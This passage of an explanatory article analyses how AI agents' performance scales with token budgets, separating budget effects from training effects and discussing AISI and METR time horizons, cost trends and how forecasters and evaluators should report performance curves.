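Newer agents also do more work on larger tasks. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit design benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra made more tool calls on circuits with more components (correlations of 0.66 and 0.68). But models that used more tokens did not always score higher. Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

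Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that people should separate spending more on a larger task from spending more on the same task. Suppose a person charges $100 for a one-hour job and $1,000 for a ten-hour job, and an agent does them for $10 and $100. The agent spends more on the longer job, but both jobs cost a tenth of what the person charges. Greenblatt would call it inference scaling if the agent instead spent $50 on the one-hour job to do it better. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost.

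Ord replied that METR's curves start out much steeper than this account predicts, with the length of task a model can complete growing as fast as the fifth power of compute. Greenblatt answered that these curves come from cutting agents off early, and Ord agreed. AISI's curves have the same limitation, so they probably understate what an agent could achieve if it planned for a small budget.

### How a smooth curve forms

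In AISI's *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026), whose abstract is now public, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues start from the finding that overall success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the token budget. They show that individual tasks behave differently, because successful runs on a given task tend to finish within a narrow range of token counts, and the chance of success climbs steeply around that range.

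Repeated independent attempts would produce a much more gradual climb. If each attempt has the same small chance of success, raising the overall chance from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts. A range narrower than this 22-fold one means the agent is mostly working through a task of a certain size rather than repeating attempts until one happens to succeed. The smooth overall line is then the sum of many steep curves, one for each task, that rise at different token counts. Capped reasoning traces can form a straight line in the same way, when traces of different lengths finish one after another.

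Jorgensen and colleagues also found that it is hard to predict from earlier results which new tasks new models will solve. An old model's curve therefore may not show which tasks a new model can finish with the same budget.

### Time horizons at two budgets

A time horizon summarises these results in one number. AISI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's success on its narrow security tasks. It has usually allowed 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time.

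AISI reports that with a budget of 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and one recent model's rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The trend for frontier models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

The 14-hour figure is shaky, though the evidence that a larger budget lengthens the horizon is much stronger. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set in May 2026 would have taken an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would have taken eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI wrote at the time that without the cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons at all.

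Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar effect with a 50% success threshold. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of about three hours with 2 million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the same research, gives a horizon of 10.5 hours after the firm reran the model's failures with 10 million tokens. The larger budget accounts for only part of this change, because rerunning the failures also gave the model a second chance, which would raise its success rate on a task from 50% to 75% even with the same budget.

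The steeper trend is another form of the interaction. If horizons at 2.5 million tokens double every four months, they rise eightfold in a year, while a trend 60% steeper on a logarithmic scale rises about 28-fold. In that case, if the larger budget multiplies today's frontier horizon by seven, it would have multiplied the frontier horizon of a year earlier by only two.

A fixed cap can produce this pattern even if newer models use each token no better than older ones did. In this invented example, both models need 1.5 million tokens for each hour of human work. The older one can't manage any task longer than an hour, and the newer one can manage tasks of up to 20 hours:

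| Model | Longest task with 2.5 million tokens | Longest task with 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Newer | 1.7 hours | 20 hours |

The larger budget adds nothing for the older model and more than 18 hours for the newer one. Training has extended the range of tasks the model can do, but the small budget hides most of that improvement because it cuts the long tasks off. The newer model needs the extra tokens to finish those tasks, but the example gives no reason to think that they would make it more accurate on a one-hour task.

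Models in AISI's tests must have failed some longer tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens. The larger budget is 20 times the smaller one, so if tokens were the only constraint and the number a task needs grew in proportion to the time it takes a human, the time horizon should also have risen 20-fold, but it rose about sevenfold.

### Unfinished work and unknown skills

A smaller experiment shows how much of the benefit of a larger budget can come from agents finishing their task. *IdeaScientist* (2026) tests agents that write research proposals. In ordinary runs, using more tokens or rounds wasn't associated with better scores, because harder papers led to more rounds and lower scores. The researchers then set the budget themselves, using the same model on 40 papers. Raising it from the lowest level to the highest increased the average reward from 0.290 to 0.465 and the share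 of papers with a valid proposal from 60% to 100%.

The researchers describe this as a gain in quality. But if the papers without a valid proposal scored zero, the valid ones averaged 0.483 at the low budget and 0.465 at the high one. The entire gain would then come from proposals that the agent had previously failed to complete. (The papers it completed at the low budget may have been easier, which could hide a real improvement in quality.)

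AISI's data can't show which trained skill lets newer models use larger budgets. It might be checking, recovering from mistakes, planning, writing useful summaries of earlier work, or knowing more about security. In an earlier AISI study, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, a large training effect at a fixed budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

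Recording what agents use their tokens for would narrow the possibilities. *Transect* (2026) breaks down an agent's token use by activity. In one run of a research agent, it attributed about 22,000 tokens to thinking of solutions and about 5 million to subagents handling citations. However, a skill that uses few tokens can still determine whether a run succeeds.

To identify the skill, researchers would need to change it in training and then vary the budget, as Setlur and colleagues did on a small scale with checking in multiplication. Comparing successive releases of Opus or GPT can't isolate one skill, because their training data, size and reinforcement learning all change at once.

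## What the distinction means for extrapolation and forecasts

People use scaling curves for two kinds of forecast. A company deciding whether to raise its token budget wants to know what its present model would gain, so it needs the budget effect at fixed weights. Someone planning for the AI systems of 2028 wants to know what later models will do with a given budget, so they need the training effect at a fixed budget, and also the interaction between training and budget if budgets will grow. A single line drawn through several generations of models gives none of these three quantities.

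### Two forecasts from four numbers

Suppose an evaluator tests an old model and a new one on the same tasks (the numbers are invented):

| | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| New model | 46% | 64% | 18 points |

If the evaluator publishes only the old model's score at 1 million tokens and the new model's at 10 million, a line through the two scores rises by 24 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Neither model gains that much from the larger budget. The old model gains 10 points from it, the new model's training adds 6 at 1 million tokens, and the other 8 are the extra gain the new model gets from the larger budget compared with the old one (the interaction).

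Nobody has tested the new model at 100 million tokens. There are at least three ways to guess its score:

| Method | Forecast for the new model at 100 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Extend the line from the old model to the new one | 88% |
| Extend the new model's own line | 82% |
| Assume the new model has stopped improving | 64% |

The 88% forecast is too high even if the new model keeps improving at its current rate, because the line's slope includes the effect of training, as in the earlier example with three checkpoints. Extending the line in effect forecasts the results of a third model. The other two forecasts both fit the new model's results exactly, so they can't be used to tell which forecast is more accurate.

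Scores can't exceed 100%, so a rising straight-line trend can't continue indefinitely. Fitting S-shaped logistic curves to the same points lowers the 88% to 83% and the 82% to 79%. The choice of curve matters much less here than whether the model has already stopped improving.

The planner should compare the two models at the same budget. At 10 million tokens, the new model scores 14 points higher than the old one, so an equal gain would take a third model to 78%. At 1 million tokens, the gain is only 6 points, and the third model would reach 52%. A single gain is weak evidence of a trend, but it does measure progress between models. An evaluator who tested only at 1 million tokens would see less than half the progress visible at 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues warn that fixed-budget scores can miss this kind of improvement, and may miss more of it as models advance.

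### Compute extrapolation

Whether the new model ends up nearer 82% or 64% may depend on how much compute it used per task in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (James Tillman, Forethought, November 2026) describes the compute extrapolation that Setlur and colleagues aimed for, in which a model keeps improving at budgets larger than any it used in training. The idea also covers other learned ways of using compute, such as running more loops in a looped transformer or more agents in a team.

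A single enormous training task would distort a definition based on the maximum. Tillman therefore uses a threshold $N$, chosen so that tasks using more than $N$ account for at most 1% of all training compute. This limits the effect of an outlier only if the run is large enough. In Tillman's example, ordinary tasks use $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP) each and one outlier uses $10^{21}$, as much as 10,000 ordinary tasks. The outlier accounts for at most 1% of the total only if the run contains at least 990,000 ordinary tasks. In a smaller run, it would still set the threshold by itself.

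Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. The slope, $p$, compares the gains beyond $N$ with those that the earlier curve would predict:

$$s(C) = f(N) + p\,[f(C) - f(N)]$$

Here $s(C)$ is the measured score at compute $C$, and $f$ is a curve fitted to the results below $N$. Suppose $N$ is 10 million tokens for the new model in the invented example. Its own line gives 82% at 100 million tokens. A measured score of 82% would mean a slope of 1, 73% a slope of 0.5, and 64% a slope of 0. The 88% forecast would require a slope of 1.33, so the model would have to improve faster beyond its training range than within it.

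A high ceiling helps little if the slope is low. The new model would gain 5.4 points in total with a slope of 0.1 and a ceiling of 1,000 times $N$, but 18 points with a slope of 1 and a ceiling of only 10 times $N$. Tillman expects slopes to fall at budgets far beyond $N$, but suspects that the ceiling will often be extremely high or won't exist. The slope and ceiling probably both vary by subject. Ceilings are likely to be higher in mathematics and security, where partial progress is easier to recognise.

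Tillman writes that there is "pretty good evidence" that o1 and R1 lacked compute extrapolation, and that AI companies began to master it only in the past twelve months, perhaps only in some subjects. The experiments described earlier roughly fit this history. The open models that Setlur and colleagues tested in 2025 extrapolated poorly, but AISI found that newer models were still improving at tens of millions of tokens.

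But the AISI results don't establish compute extrapolation, because they don't include the models' training budgets. If a company had trained its agents on tasks of 50 million tokens each, a curve that rose up to 50 million would involve no extrapolation. Tillman acknowledges that outsiders mostly can't observe the distinction for this reason. The firmest evidence comes from small models with published training limits. The *e3* model kept improving up to twice its training limit, far below the multiples of 1,000 or more that Tillman considers possible.

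### A straight line that kept going

Assuming a plateau can be as wrong as assuming a straight line. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by researchers at METR, gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks. The researchers thought the tasks were far too hard for the models of the time, such as o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and expected the curves to flatten quickly. The curve seemed to level off slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but it kept rising when they collected more data.

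However, the horizontal axis of that chart shows the number of separate attempts. A single attempt typically plateaus, even on a logarithmic time axis. Separate attempts help because an agent can usually see its RE-Bench score as it works, so a simple program could run many short attempts and keep the best. The same weights can therefore produce a flat or a rising curve, depending on the procedure, so a forecast for a larger budget has to specify how the agent will use it.

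The post argues that many other benchmarks give agents too little work. On PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to improve a small language model, Sonnet 4.5 and some of OpenAI's coding models stopped after two to four hours on average. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, agents spend at most a few dollars per run on tasks that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour. The researchers consider a budget adequate if performance has levelled off or the agent has spent more than a person would. They also say METR doesn't know where the limits are, or which kinds of task don't benefit from more tokens.

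### Trading training compute for test-time compute

Some forecasts treat training and test-time compute as partly interchangeable, so that a model with less training can match a better-trained one by using more tokens. How many more tokens it needs matters for policy as well as cost. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the ban would achieve less if people could easily make up for a smaller training run with more test-time compute.

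In an August 2026 study, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, then a fellow at MIRI, estimated that reducing training compute tenfold requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more test-time compute, or 25 times as much. Villalobos and Atkinson had earlier estimated one to two orders of magnitude.

The study's own token counts suggest a lower rate, about 1 to 1.2 orders of magnitude of tokens per order of magnitude of training compute, if they can support an exchange rate at all. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about $10^{25}$ needed 111,300, a 14-fold difference, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the difference was about one order of magnitude.

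The larger problem is that the charts pool different models. Each point is the average score of the ten best models in a given range of training compute and token use, so moving along a line usually means changing models. Suppose three models have the same training compute. One from 2024 uses 10,000 tokens and scores 50%, one from 2025 uses 100,000 and scores 60%, and one from 2026 uses a million and scores 70%. A fourth model, with ten times the training compute, scores 70% with 100,000 tokens. From the chart, it would seem that ten times the tokens can replace ten times the training compute. But if extra tokens don't change any individual model's score, the 2024 model would still score 50% with a million tokens. The apparent trade-off would come entirely from two years of better training methods.

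The rate is probably even lower when measured in compute rather than tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, but uses only about 1.4 times as many parameters per token. If that 1.4 ratio were typical, a smaller model that generated 14 times as many tokens as a larger one would use only about 10 times as much compute.

The two gpt-oss models make a cleaner comparison than the pooled charts because OpenAI released them on the same day. Ruiloba Portilla plotted both at low, medium and high effort. The larger model scored higher at every token count, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that talk to users and call tools, the smaller model gained more.

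When the slopes differ, no single ratio of tokens makes a small model as accurate as a large one. Suppose a small model scores 40% at 1,000 tokens and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while a large one scores 45% and gains 15. The small model needs 10 times as many tokens to match the large model's score at 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens the large model scores 60%, and the small model needs 10 million tokens to match it, or 1,000 times as many. If the small model's curve flattens at 55%, it can't reach 60% with any number of tokens.

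*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. It reports tests of a single model family, the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of controlled size. The chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially as problems got larger, but more slowly for larger models. The number of tokens grew as a power of problem size, and this relationship didn't change systematically with model size. Larger models therefore solved more problems without using fewer tokens, whereas the pooled charts seem to show that more training compute makes models more efficient. The study didn't give the smaller models extra tokens, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught up.

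Ruiloba Portilla argues that limits on training compute remain useful, partly because gains from extra tokens level off in every release period. Even without a plateau, replacing a thousandfold difference in training would take roughly 3,000 times the tokens at a rate of 1.16, or 16,000 times at 1.4. But the plateaus also come from data pooled across models, so a flat stretch may mean only that the models that wrote the most weren't the best ones. The charts reasonably describe which combinations of training and tokens have reached a given score, but they don't show how much a particular model would gain from more tokens or where its gains would stop.

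### How much recent progress came from spending more

If most recent progress came from using more tokens per task, it could slow down once those tokens become too expensive. Ord attributed 63% to 92% of the gain from the first reasoning training in Claude to longer traces. Those figures cover only the step from a standard model to a reasoning model, so applying them to later progress would be a guess. Ord wrote that comparing later generations would be even more important, but that outsiders can't do it properly because public models also differ in ways unrelated to reinforcement learning.

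In December 2025, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, approached the question through prices. Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of doing a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the time a person would need. If a two-hour task costs $20, the hourly cost is $10. Ord then read costs off a METR chart of time horizon against spending, marking two points on each model's curve:

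- the sweet spot, where the hourly cost is lowest and diminishing returns begin
- the saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by only 1%

The hourly cost at the sweet spot ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Costs were much higher near the top of the curves. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, compared with $120 an hour for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but listed several weaknesses, including the small number of models in the chart. METR had also estimated the OpenAI models' prices from those of o1, which may have made them look several times too expensive.

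Greenblatt's reply that larger tasks naturally use more compute is a good objection to judging progress by total cost per task, but Ord's hourly cost already accounts for this by dividing by task length. Greenblatt and Ord disagree about whether hourly cost is rising. Greenblatt expects cost to grow in proportion to task length at first, then faster as a model nears its limits. On tasks that are easy to check, for example, eight times the compute might only double the time horizon, which would quadruple the hourly cost. Greenblatt thinks newer models mostly extend the range of task lengths over which cost grows proportionally, though some advances, such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably depended on spending much more relative to human cost.

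Ord observed in the discussion under Greenblatt's post that hourly costs at the sweet spot and the saturation point can rise even when the newer model is better at every budget. Suppose an old agent can do half-hour tasks for $1 and nothing longer. A new agent does the same tasks for 50 cents and can also do four-hour tasks for $40. The hourly cost of the longest tasks each agent can do has risen from $2 to $10, although every task the old agent could do has become cheaper. A rise in the hourly cost of the longest tasks is therefore not evidence that progress came from spending more.

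Estimating an agent's hourly cost from a budget curve can also give too high a figure, because the horizontal axis shows the most the agent may spend on a task, and many successful runs cost far less. Suppose two-hour tasks usually cost $4, but a few longer tasks that raise the estimated horizon cost $40. If the curve stops rising at a budget of $40 and a horizon of two hours, dividing the budget by the horizon gives $20 an hour, while a typical two-hour task costs $2 an hour.

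Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that costs per use can be significant in the short run but argues that they don't last, because the price of reaching a given capability level falls quickly. Every model in Ord's cost analysis was among the best available at its release, so the analysis leaves out the later fall in price. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad benchmark index falls about 73-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $120 an hour today would cost $1.64 in a year. The estimate is very uncertain, since another way of averaging the same data gives 27-fold without one outlying trend and 32,000-fold with it.

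Ord and Epoch AI may both be right. Each year's new abilities could cost more than the previous year's did when they first appeared, while the price of each existing ability falls. A company that wants to automate a job that agents can already do should look mainly at the falling price. Someone forecasting when an ability will first appear needs to know how much developers are willing to spend on demonstrating it.

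### Curves in place of single scores

A single benchmark score can't support either forecast if performance depends heavily on the budget. In the ICML 2026 talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued that single numbers obscure trends in both capability and safety. Brown proposed that evaluators report performance against compute. He also proposed that developers update their preparedness frameworks (their own rules for which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards) to account for realistic high-compute use.

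In the invented example, suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds on 60% of a set of dangerous tasks. The new model scores 46% when tested at 1 million tokens, which seems comfortably below the threshold. On a straight line between its two measured scores, it would reach 60% at about 6 million tokens. If misuse with that budget is realistic, the smaller test gives false reassurance.

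An evaluator who reports a curve still has to decide what level of spending is realistic. A well-funded attacker may spend more than an evaluator can afford on hundreds of test runs, in which case the evaluator has to extrapolate. For example, the new model would exceed a 70% threshold at 100 million tokens if its trend continued, but fall short if performance levelled off. Tillman argues that compute extrapolation makes dangerous-capability evaluations much harder, and this uncertainty is one possible reason.

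A July 2026 note from METR sets out which summary numbers are useful in which situations. If the curve flattens early, the score at some reasonable budget is enough. If it keeps rising, evaluators also need a measure of the returns to spending. Applied to the invented models, with straight lines between the measured points, the main options that need no human comparison look like this:

| Measure | Old model | New model |
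|---|---|---|
| Score at 1 million tokens | 40% | 46% |
| Score at 10 million tokens | 50% | 64% |
| Gain per tenfold increase in tokens | 10 points | 18 points |
| Tokens needed to score 50% | 10 million | 1.7 million |
| Tokens needed to score 60% | More than 10 million | 6 million |

The new model could accurately be described as 6 points better, 14 points better or six times as efficient. The note gives some reason to think that the efficiency description is the least complete, because new models often reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached with any amount of compute.

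Other measures compare agents with people. The note's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same amount of money:

$$\sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

Here $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ are the agent's and the person's scores after spending $x$. Suppose that with $1 an agent scores 40 and a person 10, and that each tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points for the agent and 25 for the person. Both reach 60 points at $100, so that is the expenditure horizon. If a new agent gains 15 points per tenfold increase, the horizon rises to $1,000, and at 20 points it rises to $1 million. Unlike a score at one budget, this measure takes the slope into account, but it becomes unstable when the two slopes are close, a problem described in the note.

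METR also notes that one long run and separate runs with different budgets give comparable curves only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how they will be scored, and says it's unclear how much this changes results in practice.

### What a forecaster should ask for

A forecast for an existing model requires testing the same weights at several budgets. The prompts, tools, scoring rule and effort setting should stay the same throughout, or the curve will also reflect changes in them. Separate runs in which the agent knows its budget are best for predicting what a user with a small budget would get. Cutting long runs short takes less compute, but probably makes the curve too steep.

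To forecast the next model's performance, a forecaster needs sweeps at matched budgets across several generations, because two aren't enough to establish a trend. In the invented example, the gain per tenfold increase in budget rose from 10 points to 18 between models. A third model might gain 26 points if the 8-point rise repeats, about 32 if the ratio repeats, or 18 if the improvement was a one-off. The sweeps should also reach budgets where older models have stopped improving, since AISI's time horizons grew faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

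Developers seldom publish the training length limit or the amount of compute their models used per task in training, though both would help forecasters a great deal. If the new model trained on tasks of up to a billion tokens, a forecast for 100 million tokens is within the range used in training. If it trained on at most 10 million, the forecast relies on compute extrapolation. Forecasters would also benefit from knowing how many training attempts ran out of tokens, because budget internalization can leave a model unable to use a larger budget. Tillman's threshold would be convenient to publish, since it doesn't reveal what the training tasks were.

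Finally, a forecaster should ask for at least one result beyond the range used to fit the curve. At 30 million tokens, the new model's own line predicts 73%, the line across models predicts 75%, and a plateau predicts 64%. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the standard error would be about 4 points. That is probably enough to tell continued improvement from a plateau, but far from enough to tell the two lines apart. The line across models can fit the next result well and still be wrong about the effect of using more tokens, so the forecaster has to rule it out by checking which models the points came from.
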